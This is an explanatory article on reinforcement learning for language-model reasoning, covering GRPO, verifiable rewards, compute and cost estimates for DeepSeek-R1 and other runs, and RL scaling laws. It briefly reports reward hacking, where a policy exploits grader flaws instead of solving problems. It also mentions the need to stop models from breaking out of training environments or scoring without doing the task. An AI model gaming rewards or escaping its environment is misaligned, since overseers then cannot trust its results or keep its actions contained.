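# Compute and reward design in reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning

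## How language models are trained to reason with rewards

A large language model is a neural network that computes the probability of each possible next piece of a text. Reinforcement learning methods grade the results of a system's actions with a number, called a reward, and adjust the system to make highly rewarded actions more likely. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning on a large scale to improve language models at mathematics, programming and other tasks whose answers a computer can check. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program assigns each one a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the highly rewarded attempts more likely.

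Models trained this way, called reasoning models, usually write a long worked solution before they answer. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, warns against taking the name literally, since it means only that the model produces an intermediate text, the reasoning trace, that works through the task step by step.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Language models write text in pieces called tokens, which can be short words, parts of longer words, digits or punctuation marks. The model computes probabilities for the next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers inside the network that training adjusts.

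Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters so that, at each position, the token that came next becomes slightly more probable. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its model DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens (Guo, Yang et al., 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). The text came from web pages and e-books and included a good deal of mathematics and code, so the model had seen many worked solutions before reinforcement learning began.

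Pretraining produces a base model, which is trained to continue text, not to answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

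That further training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers, often from human writers, and train the model to predict those answers token by token, much as in pretraining. This teaches the question-and-answer format well. Guo and colleagues argue that it has a drawback for reasoning, because people who write out a solution tend to leave out the checking and second thoughts, so the examples lack the steps the model most needs to learn.

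Reinforcement learning needs no example answers to copy, but it does need a way to grade whole responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, used a second neural network, called a reward model, as the grader. OpenAI fine-tuned a language model on human demonstrations, trained the reward model on human judgements, then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores the reward model gave to the language model's responses. Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

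Training for reasoning keeps the final reinforcement learning step but, where possible, uses a rule instead of a reward model to set the reward. Developers also vary the order of the stages. DeepSeek trained one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without supervised fine-tuning. The model reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the main DeepSeek-R1 model, the company therefore fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples before starting reinforcement learning.

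### Policies, rollouts and rewards

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next move, such as a move in chess. A language model is a policy whose moves are tokens.

A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem, from the prompt to the final answer, sampled from the policy. Sampling is random, so rollouts of the same problem differ. On a moderately difficult problem, some reach the right answer and others do not, and training depends on this variation.

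The reward is the number assigned to a rollout. Researchers call it verifiable when a rule or program computes it. The simplest verifiable reward is 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues had the model put its final mathematical answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where a program could compare it with the known solution. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against a set of tests. The team also added a format reward, weighted equally, for placing the reasoning between two markers.

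The policy received a single reward for each final result, and nothing graded its reasoning. This is called an outcome reward, whereas a step reward, or process reward, grades intermediate steps. Guo and colleagues did not use neural reward models of either kind for the reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking in long runs, where the policy scored well by exploiting flaws in the grader instead of solving the problem.

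### One training step

The algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1 is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced as a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that uses less memory and computation. Both methods compare each reward with a baseline, the reward expected on that problem, because a reward of 1 is more informative on a problem the model almost never solves than on one it always solves. PPO estimates the baseline with a second network, the value model, which is typically about as large as the policy and needs similar memory and computation. The value model is also hard to train, because it must predict the outcome from every position in a partial answer when usually only the last token receives a reward. GRPO drops the value model and uses the average reward from several attempts at the same problem as the baseline.

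One step goes like this:

1. Sample a group of rollouts for a problem from the current policy.
2. Score each rollout.
3. Subtract the mean reward of the group from each reward.
4. Divide the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how far they spread around the mean. This gives the rollout's advantage.
5. Adjust the parameters so as to raise the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lower the probability of the tokens in the others.

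In symbols, for rewards r₁ to r_G in a group of size G, the advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

Suppose the model makes 8 attempts at a problem and 2 of them are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, and their mean is 2/8 = 0.25. A correct rollout lies 0.75 above the mean and a wrong one 0.25 below it. The average squared distance from the mean is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625)/8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. So each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, as they must. (Some software divides by 7 instead of 8 when it computes the spread, which gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

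The same arithmetic for other groups of 8 shows where the pressure falls:

| Correct rollouts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success in a group of rollouts and strongly discourages a rare failure. When all 8 rollouts succeed or all 8 fail, every reward equals the group mean, so the group provides no training signal. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) filters out such groups.

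With an outcome reward, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If a correct solution contains unnecessary steps, the update reinforces them along with the rest. Only a comparison across many rollouts can separate the useful tokens from the useless ones.

The division in step 4 is not essential. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) first gives the advantage as the plain difference from the group mean, and Khatri and colleagues found similar performance in training runs with and without the division.

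In step 5, one large batch of rollouts is often used for several small updates, so after the first update the policy differs slightly from the one that generated the rollouts. GRPO therefore multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the text's new probability to its old one. Once this ratio rises above 1 + ε for a good rollout, or falls below 1 − ε for a bad one, the objective stops changing with the ratio and the rollout no longer affects the update. The developer chooses ε. Guo and colleagues set it to 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, which lets a probability rise elevenfold before this happens. They report that lower values can remove the learning signal for many tokens and that higher ones may make training unstable.

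A second way to limit how much training changes the model is to penalize differences from a reference model, often the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Khatri and colleagues leave this penalty out, as do several other large training efforts.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 problems with 16 rollouts per problem, or 512 rollouts, for a total of about 5.3 million graded rollouts over the full run.

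### Counting compute and measuring success

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers, such as a multiplication. The largest training runs of 2025 likely exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Many papers instead count GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor. GPU-hours are easier to measure, but the amount of computation in each one depends on the chip.

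RL compute is the computation used to generate rollouts, score them and learn from them, excluding pretraining. In Khatri and colleagues' set-up, one set of processors only generates rollouts while another updates the parameters. Comparing a number with an answer key takes almost no compute, but some scoring is slow. Guo and colleagues made little use of large-scale reinforcement learning for software engineering because each evaluation took too long.

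Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a query. It grows with the length of the reasoning trace, and reinforcement learning tends to lengthen the trace. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, although no reward was based on length. When the developers raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, response length and accuracy both jumped.

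The usual measure of success is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Sample n attempts at a problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. The chance that a random choice of k attempts contains at least one correct attempt is

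1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Averaging over all problems gives pass@k. For the problem above, with 2 correct rollouts out of 8, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79.

Pass@k at large k measures coverage, the share of problems a model can solve given enough attempts. Coverage can be far higher than accuracy on a single attempt. Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, a programming model, on 164 short problems, and it solved 37.7% of them with one attempt and 77.5% within 100. The higher figure assumes that someone can run the tests and pick out an attempt that passes. When the researchers instead picked the attempt to which the model had given the highest average probability, the success rate was 44.5%. Much of the debate about reinforcement learning concerns the gap between accuracy and coverage, because a training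 method may raise accuracy by making correct answers more frequent without increasing coverage.

### From o1 to the present

GRPO appeared in February 2024 as part of a project on language models for mathematics. Shao and colleagues applied it to a model with 7 billion parameters and raised its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. They sampled 64 rollouts per problem and still scored them with a learned reward model.

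The larger jump came in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem and 83% when the most common answer among 64 attempts was counted. OpenAI attributed the gain to large-scale reinforcement learning but did not disclose its training method. It reported that accuracy rose smoothly with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute used for each answer.

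DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1-Zero in January 2025. During reinforcement learning (RL), the model's pass@1 on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Khatri and colleagues put the compute used for RL at 3.75% of the pretraining compute. The model began to check its work, backtrack and try other approaches, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became more common in its traces. It was not shown examples of this behavior during RL, although its pretraining text contained plenty of reasoning to draw on.

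By 2026, all major general-purpose models underwent reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Long reasoning traces are standard, and users can often choose their length. For example, Raschka describes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026 in three sizes, each with five or six settings for reasoning effort.

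Three questions remain: how much compute this training takes and how much more compute would improve the results, whether language models can make gains like AlphaZero's with little compute, and what a different reward would change. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, started from random play, given only the rules, and reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. The choice of reward affects the answers to the first two questions because it determines how much a model can learn from each rollout.

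## What a reinforcement learning run costs

The cost of a reinforcement learning run depends mainly on the size of the model and the number of tokens in its rollouts. These are enough to roughly estimate the number of arithmetic operations, but converting that into processor time and money is harder. For DeepSeek-R1, an outside estimate and the developer's own cost figure differ widely.

### From tokens to FLOP

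To process one token, a network multiplies each parameter it uses by a number and adds the product to a sum. This forward pass takes 2 FLOP per parameter, and generating a token requires little other computation. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the training objective and takes about 4 FLOP per parameter. Pretraining therefore takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, about three times as much as generation.

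Reinforcement learning pays for both generation and training. The model writes each rollout at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and the finished text then goes through a forward and a backward pass at 6. The total is

C ≈ 8 × N × T,

where N is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens in all the rollouts. T is the number of training steps, times the problems per step, times the rollouts per problem, times the average length of a rollout.

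The second forward pass computes each token's new probability, which the update compares with the old one. Some estimates treat generation as the forward pass of training and use a factor of 6. The factor falls towards 2 if a developer generates many rollouts and trains on only a few.

N includes only the parameters active for a given token. DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion parameters, most of them divided into blocks called experts. Each layer with experts has 256 of them and sends each token to 8, plus one additional expert that every token uses. As a result, about 37 billion parameters are active per token, and each token takes about as much arithmetic as in an ordinary model of that size.

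Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning, a model with 14 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning for 90 steps. Each step used 64 problems and 8 rollouts per problem, for a total of 46,080 rollouts. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computation behind AI models, assumed an average of 10,000 tokens per rollout, or about 460 million tokens in all. The run therefore took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 5 × 10¹⁹ at 8. Both estimates are less than 0.01% of the compute used to pretrain the model. The average rollout length is the least reliable input, because Epoch took it from the visual midpoint of a graph.

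### DeepSeek-R1: the estimate and the bill

DeepSeek's first paper on R1, in January 2025, gave neither a cost nor the number of rollouts per step. Ege Erdil estimated the run's compute in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. He took about 8,000 steps and an average of 4,000 tokens per rollout from the paper's graphs, and 1,024 problems per step and 64 rollouts per problem from DeepSeek's earlier work. The product is about 2 trillion tokens. With 37 billion active parameters and 8 FLOP per parameter per token, this gives a total of about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

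Erdil calculated the factor of 8 differently. DeepSeek-V3 does an unusually large amount of arithmetic when attending to earlier tokens, so he counted 4 FLOP per parameter for generation instead of 2. He added 4 for the backward pass and did not count a second forward pass.

Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By Erdil's estimate, reinforcement learning therefore used about 20% as much compute as pretraining. He estimated that turning V3 into R1 cost roughly $1 million and called the borrowed batch size the biggest source of uncertainty.

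In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) lists what DeepSeek used, in hours on the Nvidia H800 processor and at an assumed rent of $2 per hour:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for supervised fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
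| Training DeepSeek-R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The R1-Zero run used 512 processors for about 198 hours. It produced about 5.3 million rollouts (graded attempts at a problem), which cost about four cents each.

The total covers only the step from V3 to R1 and excludes the underlying model, which cost about $6 million, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts pretraining at 2,664,000 H800-hours. The R1-Zero run took 3.8% as many hours, and all the stages in the table together took 5.5%. Khatri and colleagues give 3.75% for R1-Zero because they round its run to 100,000 hours.

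The difference in units does not explain the gap between Erdil's 20% and DeepSeek's 3.8%. To perform 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 101,000 processor-hours, each processor would have had to sustain about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Erdil himself put the H800's peak at 1.5 × 10¹⁵, and real programs run well below the peak.

Erdil's estimate is too high because it assumed 65,536 rollouts per step, whereas R1-Zero used 512. Even if every rollout had reached the maximum length DeepSeek allowed, the run would have produced about 211 billion tokens, a tenth of his figure. With his average of 4,000 tokens per rollout, the disclosed settings give 21 billion tokens and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.2% of pretraining compute. The true average was probably higher, because responses grew longer during the run, but even an average of 12,000 tokens would keep the share below 1%.

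Reinforcement learning used 3.8% as much processor time as pretraining but did less than 1% as much arithmetic. The corrected figures imply that the processors ran at 1% to 4% of their peak speed during reinforcement learning, compared with about 23% during pretraining. Erdil had considered a rate near 5% and dismissed it as unrealistic. He overestimated the number of tokens about a hundredfold but underestimated the processor time each one needed. These errors partly cancelled, so his price estimate was only about three times too high.

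GPU-hours are a better guide to a developer's costs than FLOP estimates, because developers pay for GPU-hours. FLOP estimates are still useful when nothing else is available, but for reinforcement learning they can be wrong by a factor of a hundred when the batch size is a guess.

### Other published budgets

The public figures vary in kind as well as in size:

| Run | Disclosed or estimated cost | Share of pretraining |
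|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | under 0.01% of FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3, all training after pretraining | 5,000 H800-hours | 0.2% of GPU-hours |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 H100-hours | under 1% of FLOP |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 101,000 H800-hours | 3.8% of GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1, all stages | 147,000 H800-hours | 5.5% of GPU-hours |
| Largest run by Khatri and colleagues | 100,000 GB200-hours | not given |

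DeepSeek's two entries are the most directly comparable because they use the same hardware and base model. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for V3, released in December 2024, took 5,000 GPU-hours, excluding context-length extension, while R1 took about thirty times as many GPU-hours.

Llama-Nemotron Ultra is Nvidia's 253-billion-parameter reasoning model, developed from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Nvidia disclosed the GPU-hours for its reinforcement learning run, and Epoch AI converted them to about 10²³ FLOP by assuming the GPUs ran at 30% of their peak speed. If they ran as slowly as R1-Zero's apparently did, the true figure would be a tenth of that or less.

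The small budgets of Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron Ultra also leave out work that other companies paid for. Before reinforcement learning, Microsoft fine-tuned its model on reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, and Nvidia used traces from DeepSeek-R1. Because both models could already reason at length when reinforcement learning began, their budgets are a poor guide to what the first reasoning models cost.

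Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 processor-hours on GB200s, a newer Nvidia generation, to train a model with only 8 billion parameters. They wanted to see how performance changes over a long run.

OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train its reasoning models with RL, but when it released o3 in April 2025, it showed a graph of AIME scores against training compute on which o3 had ten times as much as o1. The presenters did not say what kind of compute the axis measured. Epoch AI infers that it was RL compute, because the graph includes an early version of o1 that scored around 25% with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. If that figure included pretraining, the model would hardly have solved any of the problems. Khatri and colleagues report a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. Converting either ratio to GPU-hours would require a figure for one of the two models.

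### Why the processors are slow

During training, a processor can work on all the tokens of a finished text in parallel. Generation must produce tokens one at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the processor fetches the model's active parameters from memory, along with stored data about the preceding text, and it often spends more time waiting for memory than calculating.

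Reiner Pope, who heads the chip start-up MatX and used to work on Google's AI chips, went through this arithmetic in a 2026 blackboard lecture for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, a MatX investor. The standard remedy is to generate many texts together, so that each fetch of the parameters serves all of them. Pope estimated that generating them separately can be up to a thousand times less efficient. This remedy helps only so far, because each rollout has its own stored data about the preceding text, which grows with the rollout's length. Pope and Patel saw evidence of the problem in AI companies' prices, which are about three to five times higher for tokens the model writes than for tokens it only reads.

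Long reasoning traces add a second delay. At 50 tokens per second, roughly the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to customers, a rollout of 32,768 tokens takes about eleven minutes, and extra processors do not shorten it. Other rollouts in the same batch may finish after one minute, and if the update has to wait for the whole batch, their processors sit idle. Dylan Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, add that copying the updated parameters back to the generating machines leaves hardware underused.

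The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes several ways DeepSeek reduced these delays. An extra component of the model drafts tokens ahead of time, and the main network checks them together, which speeds up the longest rollouts in particular. Checking answers and running code take time but need no graphics processor, so the team ran them while other rollouts were still in progress. For the update, the team sorted the texts by length and packed them into equal blocks to avoid wasting computation on padding.

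A more radical solution is to stop waiting for complete batches. Khatri and colleagues compared one such method, PipelineRL, with the usual approach, in which the generating processors complete a batch of rollouts and the training processors then make one or more updates from it. In PipelineRL, the generating processors never pause. Whenever an update is ready, they load the new parameters and continue their half-written rollouts, so the beginning and end of one answer may come from slightly different policies. The training processors wait if they get too many updates ahead, and a limit of eight worked best. Both methods reached about the same final performance, but PipelineRL used considerably less compute to get there.

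Large AI providers need enough processors to serve customers at the busiest hour of the day, so many are idle the rest of the time. A provider can use these idle processors to generate training data, because generation can be spread over several sites, whereas pretraining ties up tens of thousands of processors together. Patel and AJ report that at least one AI company does this. The company has already paid for those hours, so a GPU-hour count may overstate what the generation costs it.

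### Problems, environments and failed runs

Rollouts also need problems and a way to check the results. Guo and colleagues conclude from R1 that progress depends much more on hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute than on human-written solutions. The GPU bill covers the compute, but hard questions can bring other expenses.

Alibaba trained its Qwen 3 model with fewer than 4,000 problems in one stage of reinforcement learning. According to Patel and AJ, the problems had to be new to the model, cover many subfields and be as difficult as possible while still within its reach. A developer can judge that difficulty only by having the model attempt each candidate problem repeatedly, so it uses a lot of computation on problems that it then discards. AI companies also use recruiting firms such as Mercor and Scale AI to hire people with doctorates in science and engineering to write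 questions.

For tasks with many steps, the developer has to build an environment, the software in which the model acts and sees the results of its actions. A mathematics problem needs only an answer key, but training a model to operate a computer takes virtual machines and browser sessions that stay up for hours, and the websites involved try to block automated visitors. The environment has to respond quickly enough that the rollout doesn't stall, recover from crashes without losing the run, and prevent the model from breaking out or scoring without doing the task. Most environments run on ordinary servers separate from the graphics processors, so a count of GPU-hours omits their cost. Patel and AJ give no dollar figures for this work, but they expect spending on realistic environments to grow, including environments that each use tens or hundreds of conventional processors.

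Published budgets usually leave out experiments too. DeepSeek first tested its method on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 processors, and its table does not include those hours. Khatri and colleagues report a total for their whole study of more than 400,000 GPU-hours, of which the largest single run took 100,000. They first compared designs in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, because some became unstable beyond that point, and extended only the stable ones. Their total therefore includes runs of designs they abandoned, while the $294,000 for R1 does not. Anyone developing such a method from scratch would have to budget for these runs.

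### Why tenfold increases cannot continue

If RL compute grew tenfold from o1 to o3, and o3 followed within about four months, a few more such jumps would produce an enormous run. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that this pace could not last. RL compute could grow quickly because it began as a small part of total training compute, but the compute used for the largest training runs was growing only about fourfold per year. Once RL accounts for a large part of a developer's training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total.

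If reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold every four months, it grows a thousandfold in a year. Total compute grows fourfold in that time, so RL gains on it by a factor of 250. The largest runs at the time exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, and Erdil's estimate for R1 was 6 × 10²³, about 170 times smaller. From that starting point, RL compute would catch up in about eleven months. Epoch therefore expected the slowdown within a year or so, perhaps by 2026.

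Erdil's figure now looks about a hundred times too high, but at these rates a hundredfold error moves the date by only ten months. The limit comes earlier when measured in GPU-hours. R1's 147,000 GPU-hours were already one eighteenth of its base model's pretraining total, so one more tenfold increase and a doubling would have made reinforcement learning use more GPU-hours than pretraining. OpenAI may have had more room to scale, but its starting point is unknown.

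Epoch thought slower growth in RL compute would probably mean slower improvement, because performance on mathematics and programming had been rising with the logarithm of that compute. It also noted that better data or algorithms might have caused much of the progress, in which case improvement could continue. Growth in compute might also stall earlier for lack of suitable problems.

Developers meant to spend more. In a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning. He said that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to reach hundreds of millions and then billions. In June 2025 Patel and AJ still described the spending as generally small next to pretraining. The increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4 was then the second reported jump of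 about ten times. Two such jumps multiply a budget by about a hundred, so a company that started at R1's share of GPU-hours would end up spending far more on reinforcement learning than on the original pretraining.

Evidence published since then fits Epoch's argument but does not confirm the date. No ratio has been reported for a model later than Grok 4, and the reported ratios are for different companies whose starting points are unknown. For his 2026 lecture, Pope had no figure for the split at any developer of closed models, so he estimated it from what would make economic sense.

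### Dividing a budget between training and use

Pope divided a company's total spending on a model over its lifetime into pretraining, reinforcement learning and answering users. With more training, a model with fewer parameters can reach the same quality, and it is cheaper to run. The company wants the lowest total for a given quality.

Pope used the rule of thumb that when one cost falls as another rises, their sum is often lowest near the point where they are equal. This is exact for costs of x and 1/x, whose sum is lowest at x = 1, where both are 1. It is not exact in general. If one cost falls as x to the power −p and the other rises as x to the power q, the rising cost is p/q times the falling one at the minimum. Pope acknowledged that a proper answer would need exponents that companies have not published.

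Applied to a language model with N active parameters, the rule sets three costs equal:

- pretraining: 6 × N × pretraining tokens
- reinforcement learning: between 2 and 6 × N × rollout tokens, divided by e
- use: 2 × N × tokens generated for users, divided by e

The quantity e is the efficiency of generation relative to pretraining, which Pope guessed at 30%. He used a range for reinforcement learning because a company may train on all its rollouts or only some. The model's size cancels out of the equations. With these numbers, a company that spends equally on pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving users generates between 0.3 and 0.9 rollout tokens and about 0.9 tokens for users for each pretraining token. Pope settled on roughly equal numbers of all three kinds of token, "within factors that we're not able to reason about".

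This gives pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving users a third of the budget each. Patel objected that one could equally balance all training against use, leaving a quarter each for pretraining and reinforcement learning and half for users. Pope agreed that the heuristic gave no reason to prefer either division and thought the difference small. Under both, reinforcement learning would get as much of the budget as pretraining, about eighteen times R1's share.

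The argument also favors smaller models trained on more text. Pope guessed that a leading model serves 50 million tokens per second for two months before its successor replaces it, or around 200 trillion tokens. If pretraining should match that, a model with 100 billion active parameters would see about a hundred times more text than the 2 trillion tokens that the Chinchilla rule recommends. That rule, about 20 tokens per parameter, gives the best model for a fixed amount of pretraining compute, without counting the compute needed to run it afterwards. Reinforcement learning is a further reason to train a small model for longer, since every rollout also runs the model. DeepSeek-V3 is consistent with this, as it was trained on about 20 times the Chinchilla amount for its active parameters.

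Pope's weakest guess is probably his figure for the efficiency of generation, which he suspected was too generous. By his numbers, a rollout token costs between one and about three times as much as a pretraining token. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek's GPU-hours and the disclosed number of rollouts imply a factor of about 27 if rollouts averaged 4,000 tokens, and about 9 if they averaged 12,000. R1-Zero was an early run, and methods such as PipelineRL have since reduced the waste. At a factor of 9, a company that spent the same amount on both stages would train on nine times as many tokens in pretraining as in reinforcement learning.

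## How performance grows with reinforcement learning compute

In pretraining, researchers use scaling laws, formulas fitted to small runs, to predict the results of larger ones. Khatri and colleagues used about 400,000 GPU-hours looking for an equivalent in reinforcement learning, which would let developers estimate what a run ten times larger would add.

### An S-shaped law

Their law gives the pass rate R, the average share of correct attempts on problems outside the training set, after a run has used an amount of compute C:

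R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B).

R0 is the pass rate at the start. A, which cannot exceed 1, is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, A − R0. The exponent B sets how steeply the pass rate climbs around that point. On a graph with a logarithmic compute axis, the curve is S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then flattening.

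Take a training recipe with R0 = 0.3, A = 0.6, B = 1 and Cmid = 4,000 GPU-hours. After 4,000 GPU-hours, Cmid/C is 1, and the pass rate is 0.3 + 0.3/2 = 0.45. After 16,000 it is 0.3 + 0.3/1.25 = 0.54, and after 64,000 it is 0.58. The first fourfold increase adds 9 percentage points and the second adds 4. A second recipe, with the same R0 and B but a ceiling of 0.7 and a Cmid of 16,000, starts more slowly and ends higher:

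| GPU-hours | A = 0.6, Cmid = 4,000 | A = 0.7, Cmid = 16,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 16,000 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 64,000 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 256,000 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The curves cross at 32,000 GPU-hours, so a developer who compared the recipes at 16,000 would pick the worse one for a run that goes past that point. Khatri and colleagues found real methods whose curves cross in this way, and they fit curves mainly to estimate the performance ceiling before starting a long run.

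Raising B from 1 to 2 in the first recipe lowers the pass rate at 1,000 GPU-hours from 0.36 to 0.32, leaves it unchanged at 4,000 GPU-hours, and raises it at 16,000 GPU-hours from 0.54 to 0.58. Going from half of the total gain to nine tenths of it takes 9^(1/B) times as much compute, which is nine times as much when B is 1 and three times when B is 2.

The formula assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems. Fitting a formula that also accounts for the amount of pretraining takes many more training runs, though researchers have done this for language models trained on chess.

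### How well the forecast held

The main experiments used the 8-billion-parameter model and about 53,000 mathematics problems. The team held out 1,000 problems, and every 100 training steps the model attempted each of them 16 times. The fits exclude the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the problems, when the pass rate rises quickly and does not yet follow the S-curve.

For the largest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated it to 100,000. The predicted ceiling was 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65. The same procedure worked for Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model from Meta, when the team fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a 45,000 GPU-hour run.

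This was an easier test than the doubling of compute suggests, because the pass rate hardly moved over the forecast range. With the fitted B of 1.70 and Cmid of about 10,900 GPU-hours, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours, and the next 50,000 were expected to add about another 5% of that total.

A power law, the usual formula for pretraining, gave an unreliable ceiling on the same data. It has the form R = A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. Fitted to the points between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solves everything. When the team started the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours instead, the power law's ceiling dropped to 0.74, while the S-curve's stayed at 0.645.

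The S-curve and the power law nearly agree late in a run, when Cmid/C is small. In that range, 1/(1 + (Cmid/C)^B) is close to 1 − (Cmid/C)^B, so the S-curve is approximately a power law with D = (A − R0) × Cmid^B. Fitting a power law can therefore give the right ceiling, but only with data from so late in the run that the forecast is no longer much use.

Three repeats of one recipe gave performance ceilings that varied by at most 0.015 in either direction. Khatri and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.02 between recipes as noise.

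### What raises the ceiling

The team changed one design choice at a time in its 4,000-hour comparison runs. Numerical precision had one of the largest effects. The processors that generate rollouts and the ones that update the model run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio of these probabilities, so it is sensitive to small errors. Computing the model's last layer in 32-bit numbers reduced the mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

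The choice of loss, the formula that each update optimizes, also changed the ceiling. GRPO and its widely used variant DAPO ignore a token once its probability has moved past a set limit. CISPO, a loss from MiniMax, keeps the token in the update but caps its weight. GSPO computes one probability ratio for the whole response instead of one per token. CISPO and GSPO reached much higher ceilings than DAPO. DAPO's ceiling also depended on the limit chosen, whereas CISPO gave about the same results with caps of 4, 5 and 8. Some GSPO runs collapsed partway through, so the team chose CISPO.

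Other choices mainly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling. These included whether to divide advantages by the spread of the rewards, and whether to keep answers short with a length penalty or by interrupting the model with an instruction to finish. Khatri and colleagues also include their curriculum among these choices, which permanently drops any problem the model has solved in at least 90% of its attempts. In the short runs, however, the curriculum raised both the fitted ceiling and the speed.

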